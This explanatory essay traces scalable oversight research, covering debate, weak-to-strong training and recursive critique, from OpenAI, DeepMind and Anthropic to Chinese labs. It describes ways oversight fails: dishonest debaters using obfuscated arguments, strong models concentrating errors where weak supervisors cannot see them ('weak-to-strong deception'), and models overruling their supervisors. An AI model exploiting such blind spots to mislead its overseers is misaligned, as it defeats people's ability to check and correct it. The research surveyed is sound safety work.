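# How scalable oversight research spread beyond the AI safety community that began it

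## What scalable oversight is and who began it

Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems when the supervisor is less capable than the system or cannot check everything it produces. The supervisor may be a person, a weaker AI system, or a person with an AI assistant. The research is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and began with a small group of safety researchers, mostly at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few universities. Its two best-known methods are debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model is trained on labels produced by a weaker one. Both now appear in papers from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Chinese universities. The AAAI conference, a large general meeting on artificial intelligence, has also run a special track for alignment papers.

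The problem starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers use to train language models today. People compare a model's answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model toward answers the reward model scores highly. This depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

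Bad ratings add noise to training, and they also bias it. If raters mistake a confident wrong answer for a right one, training rewards the confidence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that RLHF actively encourages misleading behavior wherever it can win people's approval.

### From scarce feedback to weaker supervisors

The term had a more modest meaning at first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed scalable oversight as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. It concerned feedback that is impractical to give often. For example, an office-cleaning robot's true goal might be to make the user happy with the result after a few hours of inspection, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier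 to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. It should throw out a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray cellphone, and it can only occasionally ask whether anyone has lost something.

Amodei and colleagues mainly proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on a small fraction of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. As a first experiment, they suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task, such as balancing a pole. In this setup, the person is fully able to judge the work but lacks the time to judge every attempt. They also avoided talk of superintelligence, which they thought could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

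Two years later, some of the same people turned to tasks that a single person can neither perform nor judge. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called these tasks "beyond human scale" and gave the examples of setting economic policy and securing a large computer network. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) includes both the earlier idea and this harder case. It says that semi-supervised learning saves data and effort now, but that safety becomes the issue with a system of general human-level intelligence, because people may no longer be able to tell whether the system is deceiving them. Most later work uses the definition from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which describes the problem as how to supervise an AI system that may be better than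 people at most of the skills a task requires.

Bowman and colleagues still cited the 2016 paper, and other writers have since attributed the new meaning to it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Amodei and colleagues with the question of how to supervise systems that exceed their evaluators' ability to assess correctness. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives both reasons for the field: the cost of frequent evaluation and behavior too complex to evaluate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes the two definitions one after the other. Its authors knew of no literature on stretching human oversight over large volumes of AI output, a problem close to the original one.

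This difference matters when tracing how the idea spread, because a paper on either problem can correctly use the term "scalable oversight". For example, a cheaper way to label data addresses the 2016 problem but may do nothing for the 2022 one.

Bowman and colleagues also needed a way to run experiments, since no system in 2022 broadly exceeded human ability. They used a method called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the outcome only at the end.

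Their own trial used known correct answers in place of the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering hard exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. With the assistant, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with five people and 100 questions per task, and the results exclude one person in each group who did too well unaided to count as a non-expert.

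### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to let AI systems do the work of finding each other's mistakes. Their game runs as follows:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
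5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can.

Both debaters can be copies of one model that plays against itself, as game-playing programs do in chess and Go. After training, users can take the opening answer without running the debate. This kind of debate differs from multi-agent debate, in which several language models exchange answers as equals to reach a better joint answer, with no weaker judge to inform.

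Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had not thought of these points would have been wrong to decide before hearing them. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge has then heard only one line of argument from a very large tree of possible ones, but if both debaters are strong, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

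The debate method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They expected this because an honest debater needs to expose only one flaw and can choose where to attack, while a liar has to keep a false story consistent with every related fact.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose a debater gives a false count of the primes below one million. It must also give a count for each half of the range, and because the two counts have to add up to the total, at least one of them is false too. The opponent points to the false half, the debater has to split it again, and after about twenty rounds the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime, without counting all the primes below one million.

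Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, gives the general version. The judge is any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, roughly one that stays practical as problems grow. Working alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If it can check a solution supplied by someone else, it reaches the larger class NP. If it judges a debate between perfect players over polynomially many rounds, it reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, and a human judge is much less dependable than an algorithm. They worried that people favor arguments for what they already believe and might lose track of a long debate, and they acknowledged that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

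Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were picked at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time with random pixels and 85.2% with debate. The lying debater had to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Neither debater could fake a pixel, so the experiment is weak evidence about arguments in ordinary language, where a debater can make things up.

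Later work gave evidence both for and against the central claim. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano identified a problem they called obfuscated arguments. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarizes it, a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one has no short rebuttal. The 2018 scheme also assumed that the honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. Experiments with human debaters had mixed results. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges answer questions about a short story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found an improvement on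 the same questions with longer debates, in which judges could not read any of the story but could question the debaters.

Two related proposals also date from 2018. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones and copies of the current model answer those. The model then trains on the combined answer, so the next round starts with a better assistant. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, in which models already trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next, more capable model.

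### Weak-to-strong generalization

Debate and its relatives try to make the supervisor's judgments better. Burns and colleagues accepted that the judgments would be flawed and asked how far a strong model could get beyond them. They treated this as a complement to scalable oversight in the narrow sense, though the broad sense of the term covers it too. Since nobody has a superhuman model to test, they put a small model in the human's place. Each experiment needs three models:

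- The weak supervisor is a small model that the researchers train on correct answers. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and some of its labels are wrong.
- The strong student is a larger model that learns only from those weak labels.
- The strong ceiling is the same larger model trained on correct answers, to find out the best it can do.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

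PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the PGR is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. A student that does no better than its supervisor gets 0, and one that does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers gets 1.

Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do more than copy its teacher's answers and mistakes, because a large model has already learned a great deal from text and may need the weak labels only to show it which task to do. Their results, from models of the GPT-4 family, varied by task. On 22 language datasets, the PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were near in size. Reward modeling, here the task of predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer, is the closest of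 the three to real alignment work, and its PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

Simple changes to training helped. The best known is the confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that increases the student's confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. It raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. In chess, a chain of intermediate models, each teaching the next, worked better. In reward modeling, extra training on the text of the conversations raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues called these methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

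They also named two ways in which the setup is easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so a superhuman student could reproduce human errors, whereas today's large models have had no special practice at imitating small ones. Second, the tasks in the experiments resemble things people have written about, which the student had probably read in some form, while superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text and may be harder to draw out. Both differences could make the results look better than they should. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later added mathematical bounds, in which the main limits come from the weak model's accuracy and calibration and from the training objective. The paper also warns against training the student for too long on weak labels.

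The setup was also easy to copy. It works with any two models of different strength and any task with known answers, it needs no human participants, and OpenAI published the code. Burns and colleagues saw it as an advantage that success would be useful long before superhuman models exist. A laboratory could therefore use the method to improve its current models without sharing the worry that led to it.

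### The people and the money

The founding papers came from very few employers.

| Paper | What it introduced | Where its authors worked |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | The term | Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford, UC Berkeley |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Debate | OpenAI |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | Iterated amplification | OpenAI |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Recursive reward modeling | DeepMind, with an intern from Mila in Montreal |
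| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | The later definition and a sandwiching trial | Anthropic, with Surge AI and an independent researcher |
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | Weak-to-strong generalization | OpenAI |

Dario Amodei co-wrote four of the six papers, Paul Christiano three, and Chris Olah and Jan Leike two each. People also moved between the companies. Geoffrey Irving, for example, was at OpenAI for the debate paper and at Google DeepMind by the time of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

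Much of the thinking first appeared outside journals and conferences. The 2016 passage on semi-supervised learning draws heavily on an informal online essay by one of the paper's authors. Burns and colleagues cite posts by Christiano and by Samuel Bowman on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss unfinished work. Someone who read only machine learning conference papers would have missed part of the argument for why the problem mattered.

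Open Philanthropy (2017), a major funder since renamed Coefficient Giving (2025), recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In a separate program, Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million for alignment projects with deep learning systems, almost all at universities. Seven recipients, including Bowman at New York University, worked on techniques for enhancing human feedback.

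In July 2023 OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on the problem under a new name, "superalignment", which meant aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would lead the team. It aimed to solve the core technical problem within four years, using 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, using AI-assisted evaluation to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge.

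The weak-to-strong paper was the team's first. A few days before its release, Burns (2023) mentioned more than $2 million in prizes in a talk titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. OpenAI then moved that money into *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a larger program meant to bring in people from outside the AI safety community. The program, a partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million in all. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. The topics included weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight, and applicants needed no experience in alignment.

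The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it would fold the work into its other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) put the remaining staff at about 25 and cited half a dozen unnamed sources who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. One of them said nobody had ever settled how to calculate it. Fortune (2024) reported that Burns, two of his co-authors and John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, were among those who had left the company by August. The methods were public by then, so other groups could continue the work for their own reasons.

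One view of how scalable oversight spread is that researchers in China and elsewhere took up debate and weak-to-strong training because they too want to supervise systems stronger than themselves. Another is that they adopted the methods but not the safety problem, and used techniques meant for supervising superhuman AI to raise benchmark scores or save on human labels. A third is that Chinese researchers kept a problem of control and supervision but restated it in their own terms, with their own account of what alignment is for.

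## The view that the safety problem spread together with the methods

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, and its head, Brian Tse, argue that Chinese researchers now study the same safety problems of advanced AI as researchers elsewhere. For scalable oversight, this would mean that Chinese researchers took up the original problem along with the methods. If so, Chinese papers should test whether oversight works, extend the methods and report where they fail. Five papers from 2024 to 2026 do at least some of this and are the best evidence for the claim.

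### How the vocabulary arrived

The reasons for worrying about advanced AI were available in Chinese before OpenAI published its weak-to-strong paper. *大语言模型对齐* ("Large Language Model Alignment") is a survey for a national conference on computational linguistics. In it, Xiong (2023) argued from two ideas that safety researchers had long used, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Orthogonality means that a system can be highly intelligent and still pursue almost any goal. Instrumental convergence means that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources or power. Xiong concluded that AI needs good values as well as ability, and that research on values had fallen behind.

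The survey *AI Alignment* appeared two months later. Most of its authors were researchers at Peking University, with others at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Tse is also an author. Three of the four research groups discussed below cite the survey.

The survey presents both the vocabulary and the worry behind it. Its opening pages argue that AI systems bring serious risks as their influence grows, that misalignment is a significant source of those risks, and that alignment research can reduce them. They cite the 2023 public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, but warn that such answers may depend on how the question is worded.

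The survey then divides the field into forward alignment (training systems to behave as intended) and backward alignment (checking whether they do and governing them accordingly). It places scalable oversight under forward alignment. By late February 2024, less than three months after the paper by Burns and colleagues, the survey had a section on weak-to-strong generalization. It used "superalignment" in OpenAI's sense and described OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher.

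Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) presented a shorter account in Chinese, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, at that year's meeting of the conference where Xiong's survey had appeared. Its abstract also begins with the warning about extinction. A student in China who learned the term "scalable oversight" from either version would have read the safety argument first.

### Debate fails in one experiment and helps in another

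The first of the five papers appeared in the same month as that update of the survey. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a chart Jan Leike had shown in a talk, in which the difficulty of the tasks AI can do keeps rising while the difficulty of the tasks people can evaluate stays flat. The group, at Beijing Jiaotong University, proposed two phases of supervision. While AI is only somewhat better than people, people supervise it with help from AI assistants and by pooling several judgments. Once AI is far beyond people, the strongest model already aligned supervises the next one, which keeps the gap between the supervisor and the model it supervises to at most one generation.

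Their experiments cover only the first phase. They used SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and turned each item into a yes-or-no question about whether a proposed answer is correct. A weak model labeled the items, and a stronger one learned from the labels.

Pooling judgments helped a little. With the second-smallest version of GPT-2 as the weak teacher, a vote among several copies, each trained on a different random sample, raised the accuracy of the labels from 69.4% to 71.4% and that of the student, the largest GPT-2, from 73.0% to 73.8%. Combining the outputs of several layers inside the weak model gave slightly better labels than voting did (71.9%) but a slightly worse student (73.1%). So more accurate labels did not always produce a better student. Sang and colleagues suspected that the variety among the weak models also mattered.

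They then let a strong model help the weak one. The weak teacher was a 1.8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the helper, and a second copy of it was the student. The helper wrote a short note of background knowledge for each question, which the weak model read before judging the answer. Label accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9%, and the student's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.8%. Running the procedure eleven times and combining the results by a vote raised the two figures to 76.8% and 85.1%.

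Debate did not help. Two copies of the helper took opposite sides on each answer and revised their explanations over three rounds, and the weak model judged the result. Its accuracy was 64.2% after one round and 66.7% after three, both below the 67.6% it reached without help. The student ended at 82.2%, also slightly worse than before. In one case, the weak model rejected the claim that organic chemistry is the study of the chemistry of hydrogen when asked directly. It accepted the claim after reading one argument that hydrogen is abundant in living things and another that organic chemistry is about carbon compounds.

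Sang and colleagues thought that the small judge had trouble with long, tangled text and that the helpers, which had no training as debaters, followed the instructions poorly. They also suggested that debate may not suit questions with definite answers, although Irving and colleagues had explained their original proposal with such a question, a count of prime numbers. The negative result matters for oversight because a note of background knowledge is useful only if the helper is honest, and debate is meant for helpers that might not be. The experiment therefore improved supervision with honest helpers but left open how to supervise with helpers that might be dishonest.

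Less than a year later, three researchers at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab got debate to work on the same dataset. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the weak supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter one as both debater and student. Their procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers split a dataset in half and use the correct answers only for the first half.
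2. Two copies of the strong model receive opposite answers to each question at random. Debater A argues for its answer, debater B argues for the other and lists flaws in A's case, and A replies.
3. The weak model trains on the questions in the first half, each with its debate attached, and on the correct answers. It can learn in this way which arguments tend to accompany a correct answer.
4. Three more weak models go through the same training, each with transcripts from a fresh run of the debates.
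5. The four weak models label the second half of the data, again with debates attached. The average of their predicted probabilities becomes the label.
6. A fresh copy of the strong model trains on these labels and never sees the correct answers for that half.

In the paper's example, the question is what people use to lift scrap iron, and the proposed answer is electromagnets. Debater B says that electromagnets can hold and move magnetic materials but are too weak to lift heavy ones. Debater A replies that they do lift heavy magnetic materials. Lang and colleagues present this as a case where it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But A's reply adds no evidence, so a judge who knew nothing about magnets would learn little from it.

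The table shows the accuracy of each model and the performance gap recovered (PGR), both in percent.

| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Student, plain weak labels | Student, debate method | Ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 44.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 51.3 | 69.2 |
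| CosmosQA (commonsense reading questions) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 30.4 | 56.5 |
| AnthropicHH (preferences between chatbot answers) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35.0 | 70.0 |

The method also beat the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues on all four datasets. It raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points over plain weak labels. The PGR figures look impressive partly because the gaps being recovered are so small. On AnthropicHH, the dataset closest to real alignment work, even the ceiling model, which was trained on the correct labels, chose the right one of two options only 50.8% of the time. A PGR of 70% on that dataset means the student closed most of the gap between two models that were close to guessing.

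Much of the gain came from using several debates. On SciQ, a student trained on labels from one debate-trained supervisor reached 91.7%, only 0.2 points higher than with plain weak labels. With labels from four supervisors, the student reached 91.8% when the supervisors had all read the same debates and 92.6% when they had read different ones. On AnthropicHH, a single debate-trained supervisor gave no gain.

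Lang and colleagues also tried two other forms of assistance. In consultancy, one model argues for a randomly assigned answer. In market-making, one model argues against whichever answer the weak supervisor currently favors. On SciQ, students reached 91.5% with consultancy and 91.6% with market-making, below the full debate method but close to the result with a single debate-trained supervisor. Lang and colleagues do not say whether the alternatives also used four supervisors, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to debate itself.

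The paper's main contribution is to connect two lines of work that researchers had mostly kept separate. Earlier experiments used debate to help a judge reach a better verdict on the question being debated, while this paper uses it to help train a supervisor, which then trains the strong model. Lang and colleagues presented the work as a talk in the special track on alignment at AAAI 2025. The results provide little evidence about superhuman systems, because the strong model was only twice the size of the weak one and the supervisors learned to read debates by training on thousands of questions with known answers. Lang and colleagues acknowledge the small gap in size and call for tests on larger models.

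The difference from the Beijing Jiaotong result is probably due to the judge. A 1.8-billion-parameter model with no practice was confused by the arguments, while a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on debates could use them. Consistent with this explanation, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later paper by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, found that debate improved on its baselines when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

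The value of longer debates also seems to depend on the models. In the Alibaba experiments, accuracy fell after three turns because the debaters could no longer follow the transcript. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), extra turns were most useful when the researchers had weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words.

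### Letting the strong model overrule its supervisor

A year later, the same three Alibaba researchers asked whether a strong model should always learn from weak labels, even when it can already answer correctly. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) proposed using the weak supervisor only where the strong model needs it.

They trained the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question, which Anthropic researchers had studied in 2022. The training data came from ARC, a separate set of science questions with known answers. The researchers marked a question as known if the model answered it correctly and as unknown if it didn't. On the new task, the model used its own answer when the estimate was above 0.8 and the weak label otherwise.

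The remaining weak labels also received a correction, on the assumption that similar questions tend to have similar labels:

corrected label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels in the same batch

The average gives more weight to questions that the model represents similarly. Some of the labels in the average are the strong model's own, so its knowledge also affects the questions it does not claim to know.

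The strong model was again a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, but the supervisors were much weaker. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the new method had a PGR of 64.8% on SciQ, 14.9% on BoolQ and 35.2% on CosmosQA. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues scored 61.0%, −10.8% and 27.5% on the same tasks. A negative PGR means the student did worse than its teacher. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen as supervisor, the new method reached 70.8%, 40.7% and 44.6%. It beat six baselines on every task, though on BoolQ its lead over the best one was only 0.06 points of accuracy.

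A model's estimate of its own knowledge is most important for supervising superhuman systems if it stays reliable on problems harder than those it trained on. Lang and colleagues tested this with a measure that gives 50% to a classifier that guesses and 100% to one that always ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. After training on ARC, the classifier scored 89.3% on SciQ and about 79% on BoolQ and CosmosQA. It scored 63.6% on Winogrande, a harder test of commonsense reasoning, and 47.7% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, which is slightly worse than guessing. Lang and colleagues describe the generalization as promising, but it failed on the kind of hard problem where people would most need it.

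The method also gives the strong model more power over its own training, which is useful if the model is honest about what it knows and dangerous if it is not. The paper acknowledges this in its discussion of limitations, citing evidence from another Chinese group that strong models may deceive weak supervisors.

### Asking people to judge critiques

In all the experiments so far, a small model takes the place of the human supervisor. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), by Wen, Lou and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, tested actual people. The researchers started from the common belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and asked whether checking a critique of the answer is easier still. A long mathematical proof may be hard to check, but a critique of it may be easier to check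 because it already points to the steps that matter. If so, people could oversee work beyond their ability by judging critiques of critiques.

The procedure has several levels. Two people answer a question independently. Another person reads both answers, writes a critique and gives their own answer. At the next level, someone reads two such critiques along with the original answers and decides again. Unlike the judge in a debate, this person can reject both sides or accept a point they agree on.

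Wen and colleagues recruited 32 university graduates, most of whom had worked full-time in data annotation. The participants answered 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks, mostly from Chinese school, university and civil service exams, with up to twenty minutes per question at each level. On the math questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% for a single answer to 82.5% for a critique and 90.6% for a critique of critiques. A third level of critique, which the researchers tried on two tasks, raised it to 93.8%. Participants took about the same time at every level and became more confident.

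A critique of critiques takes five people's work, however, and they could simply vote instead. The table shows the percent accuracy of each option at equal effort.

| Task | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
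| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

The critique of critiques still scored between 1.6 and 8.8 points higher than a vote among answers. It scored 4 points higher than a vote among first-level critiques in mathematics, but gained very little elsewhere. Each task had 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 points. The results therefore support the use of critiques, but provide much weaker evidence that each further level helps.

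The second experiment is closer to the real problem. Wen and colleagues chose mathematics and English questions on which Qwen models did better than the annotators, and let the models write both the answers and the critiques. People judged only the final stage. On the math questions, people scored 43.8% alone, and the larger model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 63.3%. People scored 68.8% after reading the model's answers and 70.3% after reading its critiques, so with its help they did better than the model did alone.

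This held in ten of the twelve comparisons, which covered two subjects, two model sizes and three levels of critique. But more levels did not reliably help, as people did worse with the third level than with the second in three of the four combinations of subject and model. The models were also trying to answer correctly and nobody asked them to mislead the judge, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if a model did mislead the judge.

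The last experiment removed people from the process and had each model critique its own answers, then its own critiques. In most cases, this barely improved on the first answers. Results from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model show why. It gave a correct answer 98.4% of the time when it had read two correct answers, 55.5% when only one was correct, and 1.1% when both were wrong. The model mostly followed whatever its inputs agreed on, so it rarely corrected a mistake they shared.

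Of the five papers, this one comes closest to the definition by Bowman and colleagues. It also extends debate by dropping the rule that one side's win is the other's loss. But its evidence comes from exam questions with known answers, and from models with a modest advantage over the annotators.

### Failures behind a good score

PGR measures how many answers the student gets right overall. A supervisor also needs to know where the student goes wrong, because errors the supervisor can see are easier to correct. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), from Renmin University and Tencent's WeChat division, studied this for weak-to-strong training in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They asked whether a strong model might behave well on matters its supervisor understands and badly on matters the supervisor does not understand, a pattern they called weak-to-strong deception.

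To look for it, they gave the strong model an incentive to misbehave. It learned from a weak model's labels to recognize the more harmless of two chatbot answers, while also being trained toward a conflicting goal. In one version, training directly rewarded it for preferring harmful answers. In a more realistic version, it also trained on 4,000 examples that favored helpful answers, because helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict. The researchers compared the strong model with one trained on the same weak labels without a second goal.

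The second goal causes some new mistakes, and the deception score measures where they fall:

deception score = new mistakes on cases the strong model knows and the weak model does not ÷ all new mistakes

A model "knows" a case if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right choice a probability of at least 75%. If the conflict leads to 100 new mistakes, and 40 of them are on cases that only the strong model knows, the score is 0.4. Those 40 are the worst kind for a supervisor, because the strong model could have done better and the supervisor cannot tell that anything is wrong.

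Yang and colleagues first tested reward models built on GPT-2 and on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. They rose with a stronger student and fell with a stronger supervisor. The group then tested preference training, which gives the student only the supervisor's choice between answers, not its confidence. The same pattern appeared there and in further tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

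"Deception" is too strong a word for these results. A stronger student knows more cases that its supervisor does not, so more of its mistakes will fall among those cases even if they are random. Yang and colleagues checked for this and found that the score grew faster than the number of such cases, and they concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive. But the result can also be explained without deception. The weak labels are least certain on these cases, so a competing goal can most easily override them there. The experiments do not show that the student intends to hide its mistakes. The danger is the same either way, because the errors collect where the supervisor cannot see them.

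The group also tried two remedies. They first trained the student only on weak labels that were correct and confident, but this did not lower the deception scores. They then put a model of intermediate strength between teacher and student, much as Burns and colleagues had done to improve accuracy in chess. This lowered the scores consistently, but much of the problem remained. In preference training, students of the two smallest GPT-2 models did not even match their teachers.

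This work gives weak-to-strong research a way to study a failure that performance gap recovered (PGR) cannot detect. It also bears more directly on superhuman systems than a higher benchmark score would, because the deception scores rose as the gap between the weak and strong models widened, and the gap between people and a superhuman model would be larger than any in the experiments. Whether the trend continues that far is unknown.

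### Does a safety motive cost anything?

A skeptic can reply that all five papers open with superhuman AI because that is the convention for papers on the subject. Such an introduction takes little effort to write and helps a paper fit a conference track on alignment, so the stated motive is weak evidence that the authors care about the problem.

The experiments are better evidence, especially the parts that do not help promote a method. Yang and colleagues' deception score cannot make any model perform better, and they reported that one of the two remedies they tested failed and the other was insufficient. Wen and colleagues asked people to spend up to twenty minutes on a question, although testing only models that judge their own work would have been far cheaper. They also tested such models and reported that they were poor at judging their own work. Sang and colleagues tried to improve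 supervision with debate and published figures showing that it made the labels worse.

The Alibaba debate paper offers less of this kind of evidence. It describes its method as effective in all its experiments, and someone who only wanted higher scores could have written much of it. Reporting failure can also serve researchers' own interests, since a paper that warns of deceptive AI will attract readers. Five papers are too few to show how common such work is in China, but they do show that several groups there studied how oversight fails and that others took notice. In 2026, Lang and colleagues cited the deception study from Renmin University and Tencent as their evidence that their own method might not be safe to rely on.

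## The view that the methods spread and the safety problem was left behind

Many papers use the vocabulary of scalable oversight for purposes other than supervising a stronger system, such as raising benchmark scores or using fewer labels and less computing power. On this view, such papers are typical. Nobody appears to have published a study arguing this about the spread of scalable oversight in particular, so the case below is an interpretation of the papers themselves. There is, however, a related published argument that scalable oversight research in general, including work by the people who began it, mostly measures ability.

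### Oversight benchmarks and general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning and reduced each model's results to one capability score. This score, the weighted sum of test results that differs most between the models, accounted for about 71% of the variation between them. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and 0% means the rankings are unrelated.

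Ren and colleagues tested two datasets that researchers often use for scalable oversight. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of 77.7% with models' general capability, and scores on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, had one of 88.8%. Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Some other safety benchmarks gave very different results. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back, the correlation was −66.8%, so more capable models tended to do worse. They concluded that many methods for scalable oversight are repackaged ways to get better answers to questions.

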